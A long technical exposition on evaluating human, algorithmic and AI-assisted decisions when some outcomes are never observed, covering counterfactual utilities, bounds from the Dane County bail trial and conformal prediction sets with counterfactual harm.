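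| B | 2 or 5, with probability 1/2 each |
| C | 3 with probability 5/6, 6 with probability 1/6 |

The average outcome is 3.5 for all three treatments. The utility is 1 if the chosen treatment turns out better than the alternative would have, and 0 otherwise. If the outcomes are independent, B does better than A with probability 58%, A does better than C with probability 69%, and C does better than B with probability 58%. So in pairwise comparisons, one prefers B to A, A to C, and C to B. Under any other joint distribution of these outcomes, A is still strictly better than C, B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B.

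### The axiomatic reply

Koch and colleagues answer that counterfactual utilities are coherent once we are clear about what the preferences are between. The standard test of coherence comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who required four things of preferences between gambles:

- Completeness: one can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
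- Independence: if p is better than q, then a mixture of p and r is better than a mixture of q and r in the same proportions.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q better than r, some mixtures of p and r are better than q and others are worse.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when they maximise the expected value of some utility. Their theorem doesn't restrict what the results of a gamble can be, and Koch and colleagues apply it to gambles whose results include the decision, the features and all the potential outcomes. A counterfactual utility is a function of these results, so maximising its expected value satisfies the axioms.

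The circle of preferences then disappears, because choosing B over A is a different gamble from choosing B over C. In the example, the expected utility is 0.69 for choosing A over C, and 0.58 for choosing B over A or C over B. It is 0.31 for choosing C over A, and 0.42 for choosing A over B or B over C. The six gambles can therefore be ranked by expected utility.

Koch and colleagues also show that the axioms can fail if the preferences are about realised outcomes alone, which is how the critics had understood them. Assuming that the order of the two options doesn't matter, they prove that pairwise choices never form cycles, for every set of gambles and every joint distribution, only if the utility ranks the two options as a standard utility would. Evaluating all the options together under a single joint distribution avoids cycles. But the preference between A and B may then depend on a third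 option, C, even if C isn't available, and the independence axiom can still fail for realised outcomes.

People often violate independence in this sense. In experiments that Koch and colleagues cite, most people preferred a guaranteed $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. A utility that includes regret can explain both choices, but no standard utility of money can, because the second pair of options is the first with every chance divided by four.

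Koch and colleagues argue that the numbers from the gun example look reasonable in another setting. Suppose 5/6 of defendants would avoid rearrest after release and 6/7 would after cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. A judge who gives extra weight to harm caused by the state might choose release, even though it leads to slightly more rearrests.

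They also criticise Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy. It requires applying the utility to probabilities, but the original utility was defined only for survival and death. Different formulas can agree on those two outcomes and disagree on everything between them. If p₀ and p₁ are now the probabilities of survival with the first and second gun, the formula

0.5(1 − p₀)p₁ − p₀(1 − p₁)

matches the original utility when both are 0 or 1, but gives −1/21 for the guns. Koch and colleagues also show that a version of the remedy violates the independence axiom even for gambles over potential outcomes.

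Their last criticism is that, with two options, the remedy leads to the same choice as some standard utility, so the asymmetry disappears. This is true for a single group of patients, but the asymmetry can remain when one decision has to cover several groups. Suppose a new treatment raises survival by 10 percentage points in half of the patients and lowers it by 6 in the rest. Average survival rises by 2 points, but if gains count half as much as losses, the value is 0.5 × 5 − 3 = −0.5, so the recommendation is to keep the old treatment. Gelman and Mikhaeil had such cases in mind when they discussed a headache treatment that helps some kinds of patients and harms others.

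### What a critic can still hold

The reply settles the charge of inconsistency. Someone who cares about what would have happened can have complete and transitive preferences, and Sawant and Stensrud's circle doesn't prove otherwise. But the same theorem would apply to a utility that depended on the day of the week, so it can't show that outcomes that never happen ought to matter. Koch and colleagues don't claim that it does. They think decision makers should choose their own utilities, and the statistician's job is to work out what follows from them.

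A critic can also argue that patients receive only realised outcomes. Someone who compared the three treatments in pairs, and paid a small fee for each improvement, could swap A for B, B for C and C for A, and end up with the treatment they started with and less money. Describing each swap as a different gamble explains why they agreed to it but doesn't prevent the loss.

Dawid and Senn's ethical argument is also unaffected, because it doesn't depend on inconsistency. Its premise holds in the bail example, since the judge knowingly chooses the option with more rearrests. Whether the extra rearrests are justified is a moral question, and the answer may differ between bail, where the state imposes the harm, and a choice between two guns.

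Identification also remains a problem. With two decisions, a utility that really is asymmetric between harm and benefit cannot be additive, so its recommendations usually depend on a joint distribution that no experiment can identify. The critics' case is weaker when there are three or more decisions and the utility is additive. Such a utility can rank policies in ways that no standard utility can, yet its expected value depends only on the distribution of outcomes under each decision separately. Koch and Imai point out that this is compatible with Dawid's own approach to decisions. Sarvet and Stensrud's objection about unverifiable types also has much less force here, because a trial can measure everything the ranking depends on.

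## Comparing human, AI and assisted decisions when some outcomes are never seen

A court considering a risk score wants to know how often its judges are wrong without the score, how often they are wrong with it, and how often the score would be wrong if used alone. Suppose a decision is wrong if the judge releases someone who then commits a crime, or sets cash bail for someone who would not have committed one after release. The court's records show the first kind of error but never the second, because once the judge sets bail, nobody learns what the person would have done if released without it.

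This is the selective labels problem, which also arose for the early test when only the test revealed the disease. With T = 1 for cash bail as before, there are four possible combinations:

| | Release (T = 0) | Cash bail (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Would not reoffend, Y(0) = 0 | Right, and recorded | Wrong (needless bail), but hidden |
| Would reoffend, Y(0) = 1 | Wrong, and recorded | Right, but hidden |

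The court can count both kinds of case in the release column, but it knows only the total in the bail column. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes this difficulty to the data coming from the same decision system that people want to improve.

### Showing the advice at random

Ben-Michael and colleagues propose to leave every decision to the judge and randomise only whether she sees the advice. In the model, this adds the indicator Z, which a coin toss sets to 1 (shown) or 0 (not shown):

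T = π(H, B, W) if Z = 1, and T = π₀(H, W) if Z = 0

Y = f_Y(E, T)

B is now a bare recommendation, 1 for cash bail and 0 for release. A computer can calculate it in every case, whether or not the judge sees it. The rule π₀ is how she decides without it. The arrows are as follows:

- E → X, V and Y
- X → B
- X and V → H
- H, B and Z → T
- T → Y

No arrow leads into Z, and the only path from Z to Y runs through T. The comparison depends on three assumptions, two of which correspond to these missing arrows.

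**Random assignment.** Z must be independent of the recommendation, of the decisions the judge would make with and without it, and of both potential outcomes, at least among cases with the same recorded features. A coin toss guarantees this. The assumption would fail if clerks calculated the score only for cases that looked serious. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) reports that the judge in the Wisconsin trial saw the score in even-numbered cases. This works as well as a coin toss unless somebody can influence the numbering.

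**Overlap** requires that every kind of case have some chance of being assigned to either arm. If a court always showed the score for violent charges, there would be no unaided decisions on such charges to compare with the assisted ones.

**No other route.** The advice must affect the outcome only through the decision. The Wisconsin trial had another possible route besides the unrecorded release conditions discussed earlier. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final report, mentions that the prosecution and defence received the score when the judge did. A defence lawyer who saw that a client had a high risk of missing court might remind the client of the date more often.

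The notation also assumes that advice in one case does not alter decisions in others, which Raji and Liu dispute. Ben-Michael and colleagues analyze only first arrests, so no defendant appears in both arms, but the judge can still learn from one case to the next.

### How the unknown number cancels

Suppose each arm of a trial has 1,000 people. Let N be the number in each arm who would not reoffend if released. Nobody knows N, but random assignment makes it the same in both arms, apart from chance.

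| Per 1,000 cases | Judge alone | Judge with advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and reoffended | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Released and did not reoffend | 600 | 620 | +20 |
| Needless bail | N − 600 | N − 620 | −20 |
| All errors | N − 500 | N − 530 | −30 |

Everyone who would not reoffend is either released or on bail, so releasing one more of them means one fewer person on bail needlessly. The error rate falls by three percentage points whatever N is.

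The two error rates themselves remain unknown. N must be at least 620, because the judge released 620 harmless people with advice, and at most 900, because 100 of the people the judge released without advice reoffended. The error rate is therefore between 12% and 40% for the judge alone and between 9% and 37% with advice. Although these ranges overlap, the error rate is exactly three points lower with advice, whatever the value of N.

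For the general result, write p(y,t) for the share of cases with Y(0) = y and T = t, and let ℓ be the cost of needless bail relative to the cost of releasing someone who reoffends. The average loss is p(1,0) + ℓ·p(0,1). Random assignment gives

p(0,0) + p(0,1) = P(Y(0) = 0) in both arms,

so the change in p(0,1) is minus the change in p(0,0). Writing Δ for the value with advice minus the value without it,

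Δ loss = Δp(1,0) − ℓ·Δp(0,0).

Both terms on the right are in the records. This is another form of the subtraction in the previous section. Subtracting ℓ for every harmless person doesn't change how the two systems rank, and what remains depends only on people the judge released. The journal version of the paper has the wrong sign in the intermediate step, but the theorem that follows from it is correct.

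Each case scores 1 if the judge released the person and they reoffended, −ℓ if the judge released them and they did not reoffend, and 0 if the judge set bail. The estimate is the average score with advice minus the average without it. With the numbers above and ℓ = 1, its standard error is about three points, as large as the improvement. Halving the standard error would take nearly 4,000 cases per arm. Using recorded features can make the estimate more precise, but a trial still needs to be large to detect a change of this size.

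The value of ℓ matters when advice makes a judge more lenient or harsher overall. If releases that ended in a new crime had risen from 100 to 110, while harmless releases rose from 600 to 620, the change in loss per 1,000 cases would be 10 − 20ℓ. The advice would then be an improvement only for someone who considers needless bail more than half as bad as a release that leads to a crime.

If the doctor's early test is the only way to detect the disease, the same method works with the columns swapped. The errors are then healthy patients who were tested and ill patients who were not, and the records count only the first group. If advice raises the number of ill patients found from 200 to 215 per 1,000 and lowers the number of healthy patients tested from 300 to 295, then 15 fewer ill patients are missed and 5 fewer healthy patients are tested. Errors fall by 20 per 1,000, however many patients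 are ill.

### Why AI alone can only be bounded

No arm of the trial uses the score alone to make decisions, so a subtraction like the one above cannot remove all the hidden outcomes. But we know the score's recommendation in every case, and where it matches the judge's decision, both are right or both are wrong. The comparison therefore depends only on the cases where they differ. The next table splits the same 1,000 cases per arm by the score's recommendation.

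| Per 1,000 cases | Judge alone | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Score recommends release (650)** | | |
| Released and reoffended | 60 | 60 |
| Released and did not reoffend | 490 | 530 |
| Cash bail | 100 | 60 |
| **Score recommends cash bail (350)** | | |
| Released and reoffended | 40 | 30 |
| Released and did not reoffend | 110 | 90 |
| Cash bail | 200 | 230 |

The judge released 150 people against the score's recommendation, and their outcomes are in the records. Following the score in these cases would have avoided 40 errors and caused 110, a net increase of 70. She also set bail for 100 people whom the score recommended releasing, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. Following the score would have avoided 100 errors if all of them were harmless, and added 100 if all would have reoffended. The score alone could therefore make anywhere from 30 fewer errors than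 the judge alone to 170 more.

The other arm narrows this range. With advice, the judge released 530 harmless people from the group the score would release, compared with 490 without it. Random assignment makes the two arms alike, so at least 40 of the 100 hidden cases must also be harmless. At most 60 would have reoffended, adding a net of at most 60 − 40 = 20 errors. The upper limit therefore falls from 170 to 90, and the difference in error rates lies between −3 and +9 percentage points.

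Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that such bounds are the tightest the data allow without further assumptions. They are narrow when the judge seldom sets bail for people whom the score would release. If the whole interval is above zero, the judge is better, and if it is all below zero, the score is better. Here the interval contains zero, so we can't tell from the data which is better. The method also works for an algorithm that no judge in the trial saw, if someone can calculate its recommendation for each case.

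### The trial in Dane County

Imai and colleagues describe the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first real-world field experiment of its kind. The choice there was between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no payment, and a formula turned the Public Safety Assessment's scores into a recommendation for one or the other. Neither decision fully determines who goes free. Some people given cash bail pay it, and some given a signature bond stay in jail, for example because immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them. Y(0) is therefore what a person would do after a decision to release them, which differs from what they would do if actually free.

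Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases enrolled. The table compares the judge's decisions with the recommendations in each arm.

| Judge's decision / recommendation | Score not shown | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Release / release | 54.1% (510) | 57.3% (543) |
| Release / cash bail | 20.7% (195) | 17.1% (162) |
| Cash bail / release | 9.4% (89) | 7.4% (70) |
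| Cash bail / cash bail | 15.8% (149) | 18.2% (173) |

Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, from 69.9% to 75.5%, with a standard error of 2.0 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 9.5. The judge responded to the score, but she set bail in about a quarter of cases in both arms, so seeing the score changed which defendants had bail set much more than it changed how many did.

The score did not measurably change how often the judge was right. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked at new crimes, new violent crimes and missed court dates. For each outcome, they found no significant change in the total error rate, needless bail or wrong releases, either overall or among men, women, white or non-white people. They call the estimates relatively precise. But the worked example suggests that a trial with about 945 cases per arm could easily miss an improvement of three points, so the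 results are stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

The bounds show that following the score alone would have produced substantially more needless bail than the judge's decisions did. The score recommended bail in 36% of all cases, including those of 195 people the judge released without seeing it. The judge also set bail in 89 cases where the score recommended release. Even if as many of those 89 decisions as possible were needless, enough of the 195 people stayed out of trouble that the score would still have produced more needless bail. The difference in wrong releases was generally not significant.

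The comparison between the judge alone and the score alone depends on ℓ, which is how bad needless bail is relative to a wrong release. When the outcome is any new crime, the data favour the judge if ℓ is at least 1.78. The threshold is 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. Only 5% of cases led to a new violent arrest, so bail is needless for most people by that standard. Below each threshold the comparison is inconclusive, and no value of ℓ between 0.01 and 100 clearly favoured the score.

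Ben-Michael and colleagues also searched for a rule for when the judge should see the recommendation. When the outcome was new crime, the best rule they found showed the recommendation only if the risks of missing court and of new crime were both fairly high and the assessment flagged a risk of violence. This rule lowered the estimated error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing the recommendation.

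In the final report, which covers the whole trial, Griffin and colleagues found that 28% of cases with the score led to a new crime, compared with 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, however, the share released on a signature bond was 45% with the score and 58% without it. The researchers' best guess is that the score changed decisions without improving outcomes because it separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly and because bail deterred few of them.

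### Language models as judges

Ben-Michael and colleagues also applied their bounds to Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in 2024. They told it to act as a judge in Dane County and gave it the 12 characteristics of each arrested person that the risk assessment used as inputs, so it had neither the police officer's account nor anything said at the hearing. Its recommendations would have led to substantially more needless bail than the judge's decisions in every group, without a clear reduction in wrong releases.

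This is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable, and most newer research addresses other questions. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, also a 2024 model, a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o followed precedent and was not influenced by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, whereas the judges were. Deciding the appeal did not require predicting anyone's later behaviour, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-4o or the judges would make fewer errors about bail.

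*Judging by Appearances?* (2025) tests whether models that read both images and text can predict judges' bail decisions from photographs of accused people paired with reports of bail cases. A model that always matched the judges would make the same mistakes they did, so accuracy at predicting their decisions does not show whether AI could make better ones.

Researchers could test a current model with the Dane County data without running another trial. The data are public, and computing the bounds requires only the model's recommendation for each case beyond those data.

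### Using differences between judges

Most courts have never randomised access to a score, but many assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used these differences to compare judges with an algorithm.

Suppose two judges each handle 100 cases, assigned at random. The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 18 reoffend. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 reoffend. Now suppose an algorithm chooses ten of the lenient judge's 90 to hold instead, and six of those ten reoffended according to the records. That leaves 80 people released, of whom 12 reoffended. The lenient judge and the algorithm together release as many people as the strict judge, but three fewer of them reoffend, and every outcome in the calculation is in the records.

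The result applies to the lenient judge and the algorithm together, because she had already chosen ten people to hold. Evaluating the algorithm alone requires guessing what those ten would have done if released.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimate how many people would reoffend in total by extending the trend across judges. In the example, releasing 90 people instead of 80 adds three crimes, so releasing all 100 might bring the total to 21. N, the number that cancels in a randomised trial, would then be 79. But the trend may not continue, since the last ten people could be the most dangerous. Without an assumption about them, the total could be anything from 18 to 28.

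Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. In Dane County, however, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge did better than the score. The two results may not conflict, because the studies make different comparisons as well as using different algorithms and courts. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, so a judge gains or loses only by choosing different people. Ben-Michael and colleagues take the score's recommendations as they stand. The score recommends bail more often than the judge imposes it, so it could rank people well and still do worse than the judge by recommending bail too often.

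Depending on the version, designs based on differences between judges may need any of the following assumptions:

- The court assigns cases at random. This fails if serious cases go to particular judges.
- The judge affects the outcome only through the recorded decision. This fails if strict judges also set higher bail amounts or add conditions that the data omit.
- Judges differ only in strictness, so that a lenient judge releases everyone a strict judge would.
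- The trend across judges extends to people whom no judge releases.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a study of bail in Harris County, casts doubt on the assumption about strictness. In similar cases, judges reached the same result as their own earlier rulings 76% of the time but agreed with one another only about 55% of the time, close to random guessing. If judges disagree about who is dangerous, a lenient judge may hold people whom a strict one would release.

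Some defendants have no chance of release under any judge, for example because the law makes them ineligible for bail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using the experts' knowledge in such cases. As *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes the method, it fills in a bad outcome for a person whom several decision makers would consistently reject. This is reasonable if their agreement reflects real danger. But when the method is used to compare humans and AI, it assumes the humans are right whenever they agree to reject someone, so it cannot reveal an error they all share.

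### Bounds without randomised advice

A more cautious approach is to limit how different the hidden cases can be. Take a group with the same recorded features in which judges release 80%, and suppose 10% of those released reoffend. These reoffenders make up 8% of the group. If everyone were released, the group's rate could be as low as 8% or as high as 28%, depending on the 20% who were not released. If those people are at least as likely to reoffend as the released ones, but no more than twice as likely, the range shrinks to between 10% and 12%, though this range is only as credible as the assumed factor of two.

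Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy developed general bounds on the performance of risk scores in a 2022 paper, which Ben-Michael and colleagues cite as related work. If judges are randomly assigned, differences between them can be used to derive the bounds. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) similarly obtains exact values for the trade-off between an algorithm's fairness and its accuracy by assuming that released and detained people with the same recorded features are alike, and that everyone has some chance of release. If judges know things that the data omit, it derives only bounds, and only for certain loss functions.

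Other studies compare people just above and below a score's cut-off, or courts before and after they adopted the score. The first comparison assumes that people near the cut-off are alike apart from the recommendation, and the second assumes that nothing else relevant changed when the score was adopted. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method also works without a trial if, among cases with the same recorded features, who saw the advice did not depend on anything that affects decisions or outcomes. The subtraction is the same, but the data cannot guarantee the assumption that makes N equal in the two groups. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) argues that every method of filling in missing labels depends on assumptions nobody can verify.

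### Counting only what happens after release

All the error rates in this section compare the decision with Y(0), the outcome after release. This is a choice of utility, because cash bail then counts as right for anyone who would reoffend after release, even if they would also reoffend on bail.

The choice could matter a great deal in Dane County. Griffin and colleagues estimate that bail would deter only about 5% of arrested people from misconduct. If that figure holds for new crime, which occurred in 27% of cases without the score, bail would stop fewer than one in five of those who would reoffend if released. An algorithm could then achieve a low error rate by setting bail mostly for people whom bail would not deter. The 5% is also uncertain, because it depends on both potential outcomes for each person, and randomising the advice is not enough to identify it.

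Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and give two reasons for their choice. The risk assessment was designed to predict behaviour after release, and using both potential outcomes generally requires stronger assumptions. Triage scores, which Imai and colleagues later applied to the Utah trial, use both potential outcomes.

Another option is to assign a loss to what actually happens, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls a consequentialist perspective. Suppose each new crime has a loss of 1 and each decision to require bail has a loss of k, whether or not the bail was needed. A trial with randomised advice measures both rates directly, so comparing the judge with and without the score involves no hidden outcomes. In Dane County neither rate differed by more than about one percentage point between the arms, so the score made little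 difference on this measure too. Evaluating the score alone still involves hidden outcomes, and more of them than before, because whenever its recommendation differs from the judge's decision, the outcome it would have led to is missing, even for people she released.

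## Prediction sets and the harm of restricting a human's choice

A doctor who receives advice has to judge when to follow it, and people often judge this badly. Some systems avoid the problem by restricting her choice to a short list of labels they generate, known as a prediction set.

With two labels this hardly helps, because a list of one leaves the doctor no choice and a list of two doesn't narrow her options. So suppose she has to choose which of five diseases to test for early. Y is now the disease the patient has, T is the disease the doctor tests for, and her decision is right if T = Y.

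### From scores to lists

The classifier gives each disease a score between 0 and 1. The list contains the disease with the highest score and every other disease with a score of at least 1 − λ, where λ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose one patient's scores are 0.55, 0.25, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02.

| Threshold λ | Lowest score admitted | Diseases on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
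| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |

Raising λ can add diseases to the list but never removes one, so the lists are nested (each contains all the shorter ones).

Conformal prediction chooses λ so that the list contains the true label with a chosen probability, called the coverage. Suppose a hospital wants 90% coverage and has 120 past patients whose disease it knows. It subtracts the score of each patient's true disease from 1, sorts the 120 results, and uses the 109th smallest as λ. When a new patient from the same population is added, her result is equally likely to take any of the 121 places in the ranking, so the list contains her disease with a probability of at least 109/121, or just over 90%.

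Coverage is an average over patients. If one patient in nine has a rare disease, the lists could reach 90% coverage by including the correct disease for only 50% of those patients and 95% of the others. Coverage is also a poor measure of how well people decide, since listing all five diseases gives perfect coverage but doesn't help anyone choose. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, call the relationship between coverage guarantees and decision makers' goals "murky".

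Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, instead look for the λ that makes the final decisions most accurate. A shorter list makes the choice easier but omits the true disease more often, and the doctor is certain to be wrong when it does. At λ = 0 the classifier decides alone, and at λ = 1 the doctor does. Decisions made with the best λ are therefore at least as accurate on average as those of either alone, even if the doctor doesn't know when to trust the classifier. Ordinary advice doesn't guarantee this. But finding the best λ requires data on how people choose from lists.

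### Two assumptions about shorter lists

In the structural causal model, the list C is a node between the features and the doctor's answer:

X = f_X(E), Y = f_Y(E), C = f_C(λ, X), T = f_T(Q, E, C)

E appears in the last assignment because it also generates the features only the doctor sees. Q here also serves as W. The threshold affects her answer only through the list, so if two thresholds produce the same list for a patient, she gives the same answer under both.

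Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez make two assumptions about this model. In each, they compare a list C_λ(x) with a longer list C_λ′(x) for the same features x, where both lists contain the true label.

Interventional monotonicity means that success is at least as likely with the shorter list:

P(T = Y | X = x, do(C = C_λ(x))) ≥ P(T = Y | X = x, do(C = C_λ′(x))).

Counterfactual monotonicity means that this holds for each person and case. For all values q and e of the noise,

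if f_T(q, e, C_λ′(x)) = Y, then f_T(q, e, C_λ(x)) = Y.

Under counterfactual monotonicity, a doctor who finds the right disease on a list of four would also have found it if one of the wrong diseases had been left off. Averaging over q and e shows that counterfactual monotonicity implies interventional monotonicity.

Researchers can test interventional monotonicity by randomly giving people lists of different lengths, but they can't test counterfactual monotonicity, because nobody can judge the same case for the first time with two different lists. As with advice in general, people can succeed more often with the shorter list even if it makes them miss some cases they would have gotten right with the longer one. For example, a doctor might ask about fever only because influenza is on the longer list, and miss the right diagnosis without that question.

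### What one answer reveals about other lists

Counterfactual monotonicity lets us infer several unobserved answers from one observed answer. Suppose the doctor chooses from a list of three diseases, and the patient turns out to have the one with the second-highest score.

| | List of 1 | List of 2 | List of 3 (shown) | List of 4 | List of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If she was right | Wrong | Right | Right | Unknown | Unknown |
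| If she was wrong | Wrong | Unknown | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The first column requires no assumption about how people choose, because the list with one option omits the true disease. The other inferences follow from counterfactual monotonicity. If she was right with three options, she would have been right with two, and if she was wrong with three, she would still have been wrong with more.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez use these inferences to find the best threshold quickly. They treat the search as a bandit problem, in which each threshold has an unknown accuracy and each patient is a chance to test one threshold. A standard algorithm called successive elimination tests each remaining threshold on a different patient, drops any threshold whose confidence interval for accuracy lies entirely below another's, and repeats. With 120 thresholds, the first pass takes 120 patients.

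Their version, counterfactual successive elimination, works as follows:

1. Of the thresholds without a score in this pass, take the middle one and use it to make the next patient's list.
2. When the patient's disease is known, score this threshold and all others whose result follows from the doctor's answer.
3. Repeat with the remaining thresholds until each has a new score.
4. Drop the thresholds that are clearly worse and begin another pass.

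Each answer settles the outcome for about half of the remaining thresholds. If the doctor was right, the outcome is known for all shorter lists. If she was wrong although the true disease was on the list, the outcome is known for all longer lists. If the list omitted the disease, all shorter lists omit it too, so their outcomes are also known. A pass through 120 thresholds therefore takes about seven patients. For m thresholds and N patients, the paper's upper bound on expected regret, counted here in right decisions, falls from the order of √(mN log N) to √(N log m log N). With 120 thresholds, that is about four times smaller, ignoring constants.

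The proof treats each threshold's average score as an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, but the algorithm's choice of which thresholds to score depends on the doctor's answers. Suppose there are two thresholds, one giving a short list and one a full list, and both lists always contain the true disease. The doctor is right 80% of the time with the short list and 70% with the full one. The algorithm tries the short list first. In the 20% of passes where she is wrong, it also scores the full list as wrong. In the other 80%, it tries the full list on a new patient, and she is right 70% of the time. The full list's average score therefore approaches 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% instead of 70%. The algorithm still correctly chooses the short list here, but the same bias could make it discard a longer list that was slightly better.

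### Forced choice and optional use

To test the method, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people recruited online. Participants identified which of 16 kinds of object, such as a chair, a knife or a bear, appeared in a distorted photograph. The study used 1,200 photographs, including 120 for calibration. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. The researchers collected answers for every list that the method could produce for each photograph, so they could later test any algorithm on real answers.

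Except on easy photographs, people did better with shorter lists that contained the correct answer, as the assumption of interventional monotonicity predicts. The researchers had too few answers to check the assumption for each photograph, so they grouped photographs by difficulty. The assumption could still fail for some photographs within a group.

The study also compared a strict version of the system, in which people could choose only from the list, with a lenient version, in which they could also select "Other" and give any label. People were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive threshold, even though they could not answer correctly when the list omitted the true label.

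Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain this with two counts from the lenient version. Cases where people gave the right answer even though the list omitted it were less common than cases where they gave a wrong answer even though the list contained the right one. The second count is only partly evidence against optional use, because it includes people who picked a wrong label from the list, and requiring people to choose from the list doesn't prevent that. The direct comparison of accuracy is better evidence, but it covers one task, and the participants were not professionals with expertise the classifier lacked. A specialist who often knows when the list is wrong might be harmed more by having to choose from it.

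In 30 replays over the 1,080 remaining photographs, the algorithms that used counterfactual monotonicity had clearly lower regret than those that didn't. The best was a variant that always tries the threshold with the highest plausible accuracy. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez take this as a sign that the assumption may hold approximately, but their sensitivity analysis weakens that inference. They shuffled right and wrong answers among the lists that contained the truth, which breaks the link between list length and success. Even when they did this for every photograph, the threshold found by the best algorithm was only 3.8% less accurate than the best possible one. If the algorithm works nearly as well when the assumption is false, its success is weak evidence that the assumption is true.

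### When a list spoils a right answer

A system can raise average accuracy and still turn some right answers into wrong ones. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study how often this happens. Let T(λ) be the answer the doctor would give with threshold λ, so that T(1) is her answer with no restriction. Suppose she has decided alone. The counterfactual harm that the system would have caused in this case is

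h_λ = P(T(λ) ≠ Y | X, Y, T(1)) if T(1) = Y, and h_λ = 0 otherwise.

If she was wrong alone, the list can't have made her answer worse. Averaged over all cases, the harm is

H(λ) = P(T(1) = Y and T(λ) ≠ Y),

which is the share of spoiled cases in the sense of the first section. As there, data alone do not determine it.

Under counterfactual monotonicity, there is an exact formula. Take a case that the doctor gets right alone, when she is in effect choosing from the full list. If the short list contains the truth, she would also be right with the short list, so the harm is 0. If the short list omits it, she is certain to be wrong, so the harm is 1. Therefore

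H(λ) = P(T(1) = Y and Y ∉ C).

A hospital can calculate this from its doctors' unaided decisions and the classifier's scores, without exposing a single patient to the system.

Interventional monotonicity gives only bounds. The cases in the formula above still count as harm, because the doctor can't choose a label that isn't on the list. This gives a lower limit that doesn't depend on any assumption about people. Further harm can arise where the list contains the truth but she picks something else. There can't be more of these cases than there are wrong answers from lists that contain the truth. By interventional monotonicity, she is wrong on such cases at most as often with the list as without it. So

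P(T(1) = Y, Y ∉ C) ≤ H(λ) ≤ P(T(1) = Y, Y ∉ C) + P(T(1) ≠ Y, Y ∈ C).

Suppose someone labels 100 images alone, and we then check which labels the lists would have contained.

| | Truth on the list | Truth not on the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 75 | 2 | 77 |
| Wrong alone | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Under counterfactual monotonicity, harm is 2%. Under interventional monotonicity, which is a weaker assumption, it is between 2% and 22%. At the upper limit, the person would still make 20 mistakes among the 95 images in the first column, but all on images they would have got right alone. This would be a strange coincidence, but interventional monotonicity allows it.

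Observing people using the lists would narrow the range. If they got 85 of the 95 images right, at most the other 10 could be images they would have got right without the lists, so harm would be between 2% and 12%. Kallus's general bounds would give a wider range, 0% to 15%, because they use only the two accuracy rates, 77% and 85%, and not what was on each list.

The exact figure of 2% is much more convenient, but it depends entirely on the assumption that a list containing the correct answer never misleads anyone. Straitouri and colleagues advise caution in relying on it when the stakes are high.

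### Keeping harm under a limit

Straitouri and colleagues also show how to choose a threshold that keeps average harm below a limit set in advance. They use conformal risk control, a method that extends conformal prediction from coverage to other kinds of loss.

The hospital collects n cases in which doctors decided alone and the truth is known. For each threshold, it counts the cases that a doctor got right but whose true label the list would have omitted. Let k be this count. Under counterfactual monotonicity, the hospital can use the smallest λ for which

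(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ the limit.

Adding 1 to the count treats the next patient as one the list would harm. She is equally likely to be any one of the n + 1 patients, so her expected harm can't exceed the limit. Increasing λ makes the lists longer, and longer lists omit the correct answer less often, so every larger λ is acceptable too.

With a limit of 1%, a threshold can spoil up to nine of 1,000 past cases and still pass. With 99 past cases, it can spoil none, and with fewer than 99, no threshold passes. The guarantee holds on average over the samples the hospital might have collected, so an unlucky sample can still lead to a threshold whose rate of harm exceeds the limit.

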